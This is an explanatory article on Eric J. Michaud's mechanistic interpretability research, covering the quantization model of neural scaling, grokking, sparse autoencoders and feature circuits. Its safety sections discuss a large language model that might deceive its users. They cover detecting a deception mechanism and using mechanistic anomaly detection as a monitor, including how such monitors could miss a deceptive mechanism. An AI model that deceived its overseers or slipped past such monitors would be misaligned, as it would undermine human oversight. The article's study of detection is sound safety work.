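# Eric J. Michaud's views on mechanistic interpretability as a path to safe AI

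## Why Michaud thinks understanding neural networks could make AI safer

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its learned weights carry out. Engineers train these networks on data instead of writing their rules, so a working network doesn't come with an explanation of how it works. Eric J. Michaud, a deep-learning researcher with a doctorate in physics, thinks that such an explanation may be possible, that it might consist of parts a person can understand, and that having it could prevent some of the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He has said little in public about the safety benefits, and he qualifies most of what he has said with "maybe" or "hopefully".

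Michaud earned a mathematics degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. In the summer of 2020 he interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's alignment group. According to his CV, he tested ways of interpreting learned reward functions and finding their failure modes. A reward function scores outcomes, and a system that has learned the wrong one will work towards the wrong outcomes. He then went to MIT for a PhD under Max Tegmark, a physicist whose book on advanced AI, *Life 3.0*, he had read as a first-year student. His best-known work from his PhD is the quantization model of neural scaling, which treats what a network learns as a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. He finished in 2025 with the thesis *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*, and spent that summer as a resident at the interpretability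 company Goodfire. By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute, the affiliation he gives in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a long position paper with fourteen authors.

### What there is to understand

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The language models Michaud used for the quantization work, a public family called Pythia, have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

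The loss is the size of the error. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, the loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training repeats one small step a great many times:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the average loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. The formula has no term for grammar, arithmetic or honesty. If a network handles any of these, it does so because some setting of the weights lowered the loss.

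Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in this process, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity, not opacity. So when Michaud says that people do not understand the models, he means that they cannot say what most of these numbers are for, even though they have access to all of them.

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its internal activity, such as a passage being in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't treat each neuron as one feature. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

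A layer with two neurons shows how this could work. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but the layer could hold three features by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). The dot products of that activity with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the second feature stands out. But the first neuron's value changes whichever feature is present, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find it confusing. The scheme works when features seldom occur together, because if all three are present at equal strength, the activity is (0, 0) and none of them can be identified.

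A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a specific computation. The standard example is induction. If a text has contained the sequence A B C and now ends in A B, language models are good at predicting C, whatever A, B and C are. Researchers at Anthropic traced this ability to components that work together. Michaud has admitted that he has no very precise definition of a circuit, and Simon and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Most researchers use the working assumption that activations hold the values of internal variables, that layers combine those variables in circuits, and that the circuits together amount to algorithms a person could describe.

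### The argument of 2023

Michaud's fullest statement on safety comes from a conversation recorded on a hike above Berkeley, which Michaël Trazzi published in July 2023 on his podcast The Inside View as *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*. Trazzi asked near the start how the research would help humanity survive the century. Michaud gave part of an answer then and the rest in his closing remarks. Put in order, it runs as follows:

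1. Part of the risk from advanced AI arises because people do not understand the insides of the models very well.
2. A network consists of some number of mechanisms, each doing an identifiable job, and researchers could in principle list them.
3. With such a list they could say which mechanisms the network used for a given prediction.
4. A sufficiently large language model may contain a mechanism that reasons about deception.
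5. Researchers could find that mechanism and notice when the model is using it.
6. They might then avoid some of the worst failures of alignment, that is, cases in which a capable system works against what people want from it.

Experiments supported only the claim about mechanisms. Michaud had been a middle author on two papers about grokking, a surprising phenomenon in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get unseen examples right. One task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Michaud and his co-authors found that the network that generalised had arranged its internal vectors for the numbers 0 to 112 in a circle. Two numbers on the circle can be added by adding their angles, with a full turn leading back to zero. They did not know how the rest of the network used the circle. Neel Nanda, another interpretability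 researcher, worked that out, which explained why the circle was there.

This small example illustrates the safety problem. At the end of the memorising phase, the network already answers every training question correctly, so its score on those questions cannot show whether it looks the answers up or adds. Only looking inside the network or testing it on new questions can show which it does. A deceptive model would pose a worse version of this problem, because its good answers during testing could have more than one explanation, and nobody could be sure of having asked the question that would reveal the right one. Michaud did not draw this parallel in the interview, but it seems the best reason to think that mechanisms matter to safety as well as to science.

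Michaud presented the step to large language models as a hope, saying that "we might hope to" decompose their behaviour into mechanisms as well. In a short talk that December, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), he called his picture of separable skills "an optimistic story" for interpretability, in which large models might "maybe in principle" be broken into understandable pieces. He offered no evidence for a mechanism that reasons about deception, and he introduced the idea with another "maybe".

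Even if such a mechanism existed, it might be hard to use. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of what that person believes and how it differs from the truth. It needs the same ability to write a detective novel or correct a pupil's mistake, so a detector based on that ability would often give false alarms. A useful detector would need a narrower mechanism that is active when the model is deceiving its user but not when it is merely reasoning about false beliefs. Whether networks contain such a mechanism is an empirical question that the interview doesn't cover.

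Michaud also mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection, which avoids part of this difficulty because the researcher does not need to know in advance what deception looks like inside a network. The researcher records which mechanisms produce the model's answers on a set of cases that people trust. Later, when the model is in use, a monitor flags any answer produced in a different way, even if the answer looks normal. But a flag shows only that something is unusual. A harmless but rare request could trigger one, and a deceptive mechanism that was already active in the trusted cases would not. Michaud mentioned the idea only in passing and did not propose a design for such a monitor.

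Either form of the plan depends on how complete the list of mechanisms is. Monitoring one deceptive mechanism does little good if the network has a second. Michaud's remarks on grokking suggest this could happen, because he thought a network might hold many copies of the same mechanism. The mechanisms that matter most may also be ones that a large model seldom uses, which makes them hard to find. With a complete enough list, he said, one could "not worry about sharp left turns or whatever". A sharp left turn is a feared moment at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. Earlier in the conversation he said more cautiously that one might avoid some of the worst cases, which is a fairer statement of his view.

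Others in the field have since become less ambitious. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, reported that Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for a full reverse-engineering of AI models but no longer does. In Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps. On this view, a partial list of mechanisms is useful as one safeguard among several.

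That year Michaud also co-wrote a similarly practical review with 28 others, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). It treats understanding a network's mechanisms as a means to concrete goals. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, summarises the remaining work as better methods, better application of them to specific goals, and engagement with social as well as technical problems. In Michaud's 2023 interview, safety follows fairly smoothly once the mechanisms are known, whereas the review treats applying that knowledge to a particular use as an unsolved problem in itself. Because so many people wrote the review, it cannot show how far Michaud's own view had shifted, if it had.

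### Steam engines, and the risk of speeding AI up

Michaud's other reason for optimism in the interview was historical. People built steam engines before they had the modern science of thermodynamics, and he said the engineering of neural networks has similarly run ahead of the science. He noted that the comparison was not his own. Neural scaling laws, the regular fall of a network's average error as it gets more parameters, data or training, made him think a science would come. Regularities like these "maybe point at something principled", and he thought a theory of them would be very useful for alignment, "at least hopefully".

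The comparison with steam engines shows that a technology can work for a long time before anyone can explain it, and that an explanation can still be found, but not that explaining the technology makes it safe. Sadi Carnot's 1824 study, from which thermodynamics grew, was about how much work an engine can get out of heat, and one of its aims was to improve engines.

Michaud acknowledged to Trazzi that the research was "a little bit risky" because it might also lead to a discovery that accelerates AI. He thought a better understanding would be good on balance, but gave no argument beyond saying that it felt that way. Someone who thinks time is the scarcest thing in AI safety could accept everything he said about mechanisms and still conclude that the research would be harmful on balance.

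Simon and colleagues, who also use the steam engine example, make the tension easier to see by giving practical reasons for wanting a theory alongside the safety ones. The practical goals include faster training and better performance from the same computing power, which is roughly what Michaud had worried about three years before. Their safety reasons are also broader than his were. They expect that some form of regulation will be necessary, and argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. Their reply, in part, is that people will have to oversee AI systems anyway, unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory humans can follow gives them a start. These arguments would hold even if interpretability never produced a deception detector and only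 gave regulators the right things to measure.

### Whether there is anything to find

All of this assumes that a network has a description that is both simple enough to understand and faithful, meaning that it matches what the network really computes. One reasonable objection is that nobody has managed to write by hand a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph. Simon and colleagues observe that this is why people invented deep learning. Such a function may remain hard to describe even after a network has learned it.

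Michaud responded in 2023 by asking at what level a network should be described. He took the idea from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had asked what the functional unit of the brain is and with whom Michaud had worked as an undergraduate. Researchers can study single neurons, groups of neurons, or groups of groups, and the useful level is the one that carries the most information about whatever they care about. In a neural network too, a circuit may make sense even when a single neuron in it does not, much as a cognitive scientist can say something true about memory or attention without following every cell.

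The 2026 paper divides this work among three fields. A "physics" of deep learning would describe the training process, mechanistic interpretability would be the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. The paper predicts that all three will be needed, with interpretability connecting the other two. That connection is the important part for safety, because a psychological description of a model could be understandable and still rest on the behaviour the model chose to show, whereas Michaud's 2023 plan needs a description that someone can check against the model's computation.

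The comparison with the brain does not prove that such a description exists. Neuroscientists have not reduced the brain to a list of understood parts either, though they work under much worse conditions because they cannot record every cell or rerun the brain's development with one thing changed. Before he turned to AI, Michaud worked with astronomers searching for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and he told Trazzi that a person could spend a whole life on that search and find nothing. Michaud answered "Hopefully not" when Trazzi suggested that interpreting neural networks might turn out the same way.

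Michaud has a second reason to study neural networks, which does not depend on safety. Trazzi introduced Michaud's research as part of a broader interest in the nature of intelligent systems, and the word "minds" in the title of Michaud's thesis fits that description. Simon and colleagues suggest that the principles by which artificial networks learn might also help explain biological intelligence, just as thermodynamics explained far more than engines and the theory of flight developed for aeroplanes also explained how birds fly. Language models are trained on text written by people, so working out what structure a network has found in that text would also teach us something about the people who wrote it.

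## The view that networks are made of discrete parts

Michaud's 2023 plan requires a list of a network's mechanisms, and the quantization model is his account of what might be on that list. He published the model that year as first author, with Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark. It assumes that a large network's computation decomposes into simpler parts, and that only a few of those parts matter for any one input. Michaud attributes both assumptions to interpretability research in general. A network continuing a recipe, for example, probably doesn't use anything it has learned about chess openings.

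Michaud adds two assumptions of his own, that a network learns each part fully or not at all and that how often the parts are useful follows a power law. He calls the parts quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum could be a fact, such as who was US president in 2020, or a procedure, such as adding two numbers. Its use frequency is the share of text tokens that it helps the model predict. Basic grammar helps all the time, but knowing where Max Tegmark works might help on one token in a million or a billion.

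The phrase "fully or not at all" describes how learning an algorithm affects the loss, not how the weights change, since training moves them in tiny steps. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, he conceded that one could always measure how far the weights are from a setting that implements some algorithm, and watch that distance shrink. But he claimed that the pieces of an algorithm such as induction do little good until they work together, so the loss on the tokens that need it stays high for a long time and then drops within a short window. He contrasted this with the view that a network is a smooth approximation to some function and a bigger network is the same approximation at a higher resolution. If that view is right, there may be no discrete parts to list.

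### From use frequencies to a scaling law

As networks grow, their average loss falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. To reconcile these observations, Michaud and his co-authors proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a very large number of small jumps.

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used, and let *p*_k be the use frequency of quantum *k*. The power-law assumption is that

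p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on such tokens by a fixed amount. A network with limited room does best to learn the most frequent quanta first. Once it has learned *n* of them, the tokens it still predicts badly are those that need a later quantum. Their share is the sum of the remaining frequencies, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. The average loss is therefore

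L_n ≈ L∞ + C n^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became, C is a constant, and C n^−α is the reducible loss.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. The loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, because the rarer quanta seldom appear in the training text. Suppose a quantum has to appear τ times before the network learns it. Quantum *k* appears about D·p_k times in D tokens, so the last quantum the network learns is the quantum *n* for which D·p_n = τ. Then *n* is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

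When α = 1, a network with 10 quanta lacks the quantum needed on about 6% of tokens, and a network with 100 quanta lacks it on about 0.6%, so the reducible loss falls tenfold. Going from 10 to 100 quanta takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data, because the hundredth quantum is a hundred times rarer than the tenth. Real language models improve far more slowly. For the Pythia models, Michaud and his co-authors measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083, at which ten times the parameters lower the loss by only about 17%.

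The derivation does not fix the value of α. The quantization model takes one exponent as given and predicts the other from it, so its main numerical prediction is that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters.

### What a list of quanta would offer

The paper concludes that if the hypothesis is correct, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". Researchers could then look for each quantum in the weights and describe training as the network learning one quantum after another. They might also translate the quanta into something like code and run that instead of the network. In a talk that December, Michaud contrasted this approach with common practice, in which researchers often pick a neuron and ask what it does, or pick a behaviour and look for its cause. He wanted an automatic way to find the right things to study.

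If larger networks learn the same skills in the same order as smaller ones, and just learn more of them, then what researchers find in a small model should still be there in a large one. Michaud and his co-authors also suggested that people could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This would be valuable for safety, because developers could estimate how large a model would have to be to acquire a dangerous skill before they trained one of that size. But they would have to name the skill and count its uses in a huge body of text, which is much easier for a skill like putting a comma after "however" than for deception.

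### The experiments

Michaud and his co-authors first built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, for which their assumptions hold. In each subtask, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. A separate set of bits identified the subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained small networks with between 10 and 500 hidden neurons, on up to five million examples.

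The average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the choice of task made sudden learning likely. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help a network guess whether the total is odd, so a partial solution doesn't lower the loss, whereas in much of language it would. The theory predicted an exponent of about 0.29 for training steps, but the researchers measured about 0.45, because the rarer subtasks took less extra time to learn than they had expected.

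To study real language, they ran seven Pythia models on about ten million tokens of test text and recorded each model's loss on every token. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud told Trazzi that these tokens tended to involve facts. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, which doesn't fit the simple picture of one quantum per token. The losses also didn't form the separate solved and unsolved groups that one would expect from the artificial task.

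In the third experiment, the researchers tried to find the quanta. For a given token, the gradient of the loss measures how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction. If a network uses the same mechanism on two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that pythia-70m, the smallest model, predicted with more than 90% confidence. They left out many that the model could get right by copying from earlier in the text, compared the gradients of every pair, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

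Many of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. Another contained line breaks in documents with lines of limited length, which a model can predict only by tracking line length. Simpler groups contained the "t" in "don't" or the comma after "however". Other groups were incoherent, and in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* he called some junk. The algorithm has to put every token in exactly one group, so it would produce discrete groups whether or not the network had discrete skills. The evidence for the hypothesis is that so many groups had a sensible theme.

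The sizes of the groups are weaker evidence. If they reflect use frequencies, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08, given the exponent for Pythia. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and his co-authors put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also ran the method on their artificial task, where they knew the slope should be −1.4, and got about −1.1. With an error that large on a known case, the method can't do much to confirm a prediction of −1.08. The sample is also a problem, because the researchers clustered only tokens that the model already predicted almost perfectly, and these contribute very little to the average loss that a scaling law describes.

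### Whether the jumps are real

The quantization model was partly a response to reports of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones seem to lack. About a month after the first version of Michaud's paper appeared, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. If a model has to give a five-digit sum and only a perfect answer counts, it scores about 3% when it gets each digit right half the time, and 59% when it gets each digit right 90% of the time. The score can stay near zero and then rise sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily, and the jump mostly disappears with a smoother measure.

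Michaud replies that predicting a single token can depend on many quanta. He calls such a token polygenic, a term from genetics for traits that many genes influence. If a token depends on fifty quanta that models acquire at different sizes, its loss will fall gradually as models grow, even though the network learns each quantum all at once. A test score would jump if it depended on one quantum, or on several that models acquire at about the same size. This is consistent, but it lets the hypothesis accommodate a smooth curve as easily as a sharp one. The 2023 paper concedes that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout, and says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

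The sharp drops in loss on single tokens are harder to attribute to scoring, since loss is a smooth measure, but they could be noise. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end up better at different things. Michaud and his co-authors had one run for each model size, so a drop between two sizes might have been due to chance. Seed noise does show up in pythia-160m, one of the smaller models. In the paper, they proposed training several models of each size and checking whether the average loss over seeds also drops suddenly.

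*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes close to that test with models that learn addition. It measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which has no built-in threshold. The results across random seeds still fell into two clusters, so the scoring did not cause the suddenness in this case. That is good evidence for all-or-nothing learning on one narrow task. The result fits less well with the idea that networks learn their quanta in a fixed order, because which networks acquired the skill depended partly on chance.

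There is also some evidence from broader tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large collections of exam questions, in English and Chinese. Performance began to improve once the loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore seem to have explained many of the reported jumps but not all of them. Even so, a jump on an exam that covers dozens of subjects is very different from an indivisible skill, and is little evidence about whether the rest of what a model learns comes in pieces.

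### Other explanations of scaling laws

The prediction that loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters once had modest support. The best-known measurements, from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. With 0.34 for parameters, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, while some rival theories predict equal exponents. Michaud told Trazzi that the result was in the right direction but not exactly what he would like. Other studies were scattered on both sides, and he called the overall picture "a total mess".

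The Chinchilla result, the best-known measurement of these scaling exponents, no longer favors Michaud's quantization model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, extracted the original data and fitted them again. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used the same data and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the quantization model would predict 0.26 for data. They also found that the data exponent varied with the size of the model, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, so it may be a mistake to look for a single number. In 2023 Michaud judged such measurements too messy to support or contradict his model, and that still seems right.

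Barkeshli and colleagues also reanalysed Michaud's Pythia figures. He had fitted a power law that falls to zero, without the constant L∞. Including the constant nearly doubles the exponent, which moves the expected slope for the group sizes from −1.08 to roughly −1.16. That is closer to the −1.24 he measured, but the clustering method is too imprecise for the improvement to matter much.

Their main experiment raises a deeper problem. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 links, and trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next node at every step of random walks through it. Each link comes up equally often in the long run, so if the links are the things to be learned, their frequencies do not follow a power law. The quantization model would then predict a loss that falls in a straight line until the network has learned every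 link. Instead, the loss fell as a power law with both parameters and data, which fitted the results much better than an exponential curve did.

Part of the explanation may be that a network can learn a link and still estimate its probability slightly wrong. Counting how often each step occurs gives estimates whose error shrinks gradually, in proportion to 1/D. The all-or-nothing assumption leaves out this gradual refinement. Language modelling must also involve some of it, since a model has to assign sensible probabilities to several plausible next words.

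Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an alternative for natural language. The further apart two words are, the weaker the statistical connection between them, and a model needs more data to tell a weak connection from chance. More data therefore lets the model use words further back. The researchers measured how fast these connections weaken with distance (exponent β) and how much each additional word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word (exponent γ). From these they predict a data exponent of γ/(2β).

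For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the models they trained. This is more impressive than the quantization model's success with language, because they obtained the exponent from the text without fitting it to the loss curves. However, they only tested context lengths up to a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for the largest models.

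These results don't rule out quanta. In 2023 Michaud claimed only that his story could be true of data with the right structure, and he told Trazzi that whether language has that structure was an open question. Cagnetta and colleagues note that other researchers have since proved versions of his story for several simple settings, including the artificial task with the 500 subtasks. Their own theory somewhat resembles his, since each distance becomes useful only once there is enough data. But Michaud has lost the easiest argument for his view. We would expect a power law in the loss if networks learned discrete skills with power-law frequencies, but a random walk with no such frequencies also produces one.

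Researchers still find the model useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how loss depends on parameters and data together, on the grounds that both limit how many skills a network can learn. Michaud's original version treated the two limits separately, which he and his co-authors listed as a weakness. A formula like this could predict losses well even if the skills it assumes don't exist.

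### The weak quanta hypothesis

In January 2026 Michaud described his position as a "weak quanta hypothesis", and admitted that no clean experiment could now falsify the theory. It became this hard to test because each of the objections above has an answer that preserves it. If the loss on a token falls smoothly, the token may depend on many quanta. Incoherent clusters may result from the clustering method, and a wrong exponent may mean only that quanta take up different amounts of room. Each of these explanations is reasonable, and some are probably true, but together they leave very little network behavior that would count against the theory.

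This view would be easier to test if researchers could predict a model's quanta before training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that they can identify quanta only after training, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. It also objects that Michaud treats skills as independent, when some may depend on others.

In 2023 he was already cautious. He called the match between cluster sizes and the scaling law "a very tentative result", and said of the model, "Who knows whether this is even the right model for thinking about the networks." He hoped it might be a first attempt at a paradigm for the science of deep learning, but expected the truth to be trickier. Still, he and his co-authors wrote as though further work could answer the question, by training more seeds or studying the insides of networks. His later admission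 is more damaging than these doubts because it concerns whether experiments can settle the question at all.

Interpretability may not need the whole theory. To notice when a model is using a particular mechanism, researchers have to separate it from the rest of the network, and it helps if few others are active at the same time. It doesn't matter whether the mechanism appeared suddenly or gradually during training, or whether the frequencies with which mechanisms are used follow a power law. If Michaud gave up both assumptions he added, he would lose his explanation of scaling laws and the forecasts that might come with it, but he could keep most of his 2023 plan for safety. He would still have to find the parts, and he made little progress on that when he tried gradient clustering on a very small model.

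## Where features and circuits fall short as the parts of a network

Gradient clustering did not give Michaud a reliable list of quanta, but other researchers were already extracting candidate parts from language models, millions of them in the largest cases. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Michaud has two reasons not to equate these directions with the quanta, though he finds the idea tempting. The dictionary has no natural size, and some of what a network represents doesn't lie along a single direction.

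### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the model they want to understand. If *x* is the activity of one layer, a list of *d* numbers, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns *x* into a longer list *f* of N numbers, called latents. In the simplest version, σ sets every negative value to zero, so most latents can be off at any moment. Each latent has its own direction, which is one column of W_d, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts the four sets of weights to make this quantity small:

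‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths, and λ sets how much error to accept in order to use fewer latents. Without this penalty, any *d* independent directions could reproduce the activity perfectly, and nothing would favour meaningful ones.

An SAE can undo superposition in the earlier example of two neurons holding three features. The SAE has one latent for each of the three feature directions, and its encoder takes the dot product of the activity with each direction. When only the second feature is present, only its latent gets a positive value. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only that latent active, and its direction reproduces the activity exactly.

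Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why one might go further and call such features quanta. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and one latent captures it. Each time a feature appears, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one, so a new latent lowers the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the feature's frequency. An SAE with N latents therefore minimizes its loss by covering the N most frequent features, just as a network in the quantization model learns its most frequent quanta first. If the features' frequencies follow the same power law, the avoidable loss again falls as N^−α. This picture also fits a finding by researchers at Anthropic that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, so larger SAEs pick up rarer ones.

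### Circuits made of features

A single feature is an odd match for a quantum, because a quantum can be a procedure, while a feature is only a value that some procedure produces or uses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues tried to recover the procedures by connecting features into circuits.

They trained SAEs on every layer of pythia-70m and treated the latents as steps in the model's computation. To find the ones that mattered for a behaviour, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number *m* for how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". They then estimated how much *m* would change if a latent took the value it has on the other input:

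effect ≈ ∇_a m · (a_other − a)

Here *a* is the latent's value and ∇_a m is the rate at which *m* changes with it. The approximation avoids running the model again for every latent. To make it more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the latents with large effects and the connections between those latents that also had large effects. They also kept the part of the activity that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, which was between 1% and 15% of the activity's variance.

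For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these units explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The comparison favours the features, because each leftover error term counts as one unit but can contain a great deal, and leaving out the errors in the main stream of activity severely disrupted the model. There was also a trade-off between how much of a behaviour a circuit explains and how easily a person can read it. The researchers labelled by hand a circuit of 86 units for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", but it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the clause.

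Their most useful experiment removed an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its answers, examined what each responded to, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the accuracies in percent. The ideal accuracy for gender is 50%, because at that level the answers no longer reveal it.

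| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers never used a labelled example that separated gender from profession. They abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. This experiment is the closest any of Michaud's papers comes to his 2023 plan for safety. The training answers had two possible explanations, and people looked inside the model to remove the wrong one. Marks and colleagues similarly note that a model might learn to win its overseers' approval when approval and good behaviour earn the same reward. But gender is easy to recognise once a feature for it turns up, and a person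 could read all 67 features.

They also automated the search, using behaviours found with variants of Michaud's clustering method, and obtained circuits for thousands of them. Some clusters turned out to combine several mechanisms. One contained tokens that continue a sequence, such as the "4" that the model has to predict after a new "A" when "A3" appeared earlier. Its circuit combined a general feature for counting upwards with several narrow features for copying from particular patterns, although the cluster had looked like one skill. Another cluster, for predicting "to", contained two mechanisms. Circuits can therefore be used to correct a list of quanta based on behaviour alone, but only if their features are the right units.

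### Why the dictionary has no natural size

An SAE's features depend on how many latents the researcher gives it. If a model represents spaniels and poodles by directions 30 degrees apart, a single latent halfway between them can stand for both, but it leaves an error of about 7% of the squared length each time. A separate latent for each breed removes that error, and a penalty on the number of active latents is no higher because only one is active at a time. An SAE with spare latents will therefore tend to give each breed its own. A still larger SAE might separate spaniels in novels from spaniels in advertisements.

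Researchers call this feature splitting. None of the dictionaries in the example is wrong. Which one the SAE learns depends on N, a setting of the SAE, whereas Michaud's quanta are supposed to be facts about the model.

Splitting also weakens the evidence for the comparison. When a larger SAE has a latent for a rarer concept, that latent may represent something the smaller SAE missed, or a narrower part of something the smaller SAE already represented. In both cases, SAEs would appear to learn concepts in order of frequency.

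### Features that are not single directions

Michaud's other objection comes from work he did with Joshua Engels. SAEs assume that each feature is one direction, present to varying degrees. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions.

Any two unrelated features could pass for one feature with two dimensions, so they needed a definition that excludes this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates them into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

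- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and in one of them *b* is always zero.

Latitude and longitude might meet the independence condition, and breeds of dog, each with its own direction, might form a mixture. A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. For example, on a continuous circle of radius 1, if the horizontal position is 1, the vertical position must be 0. The coordinates are therefore not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. Real activity seldom fits these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how far each candidate was from meeting them.

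To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the activity that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found that the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on their combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

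Such a circle might be a by-product that the model never uses. This is a real possibility because GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of them and 125 of 144 similar problems about months, while Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers therefore intervened in Mistral and Llama, which could do the task. In the activity for the starting day, they moved the point on the circle to a different day and set everything else to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity with that from a prompt about the other day.

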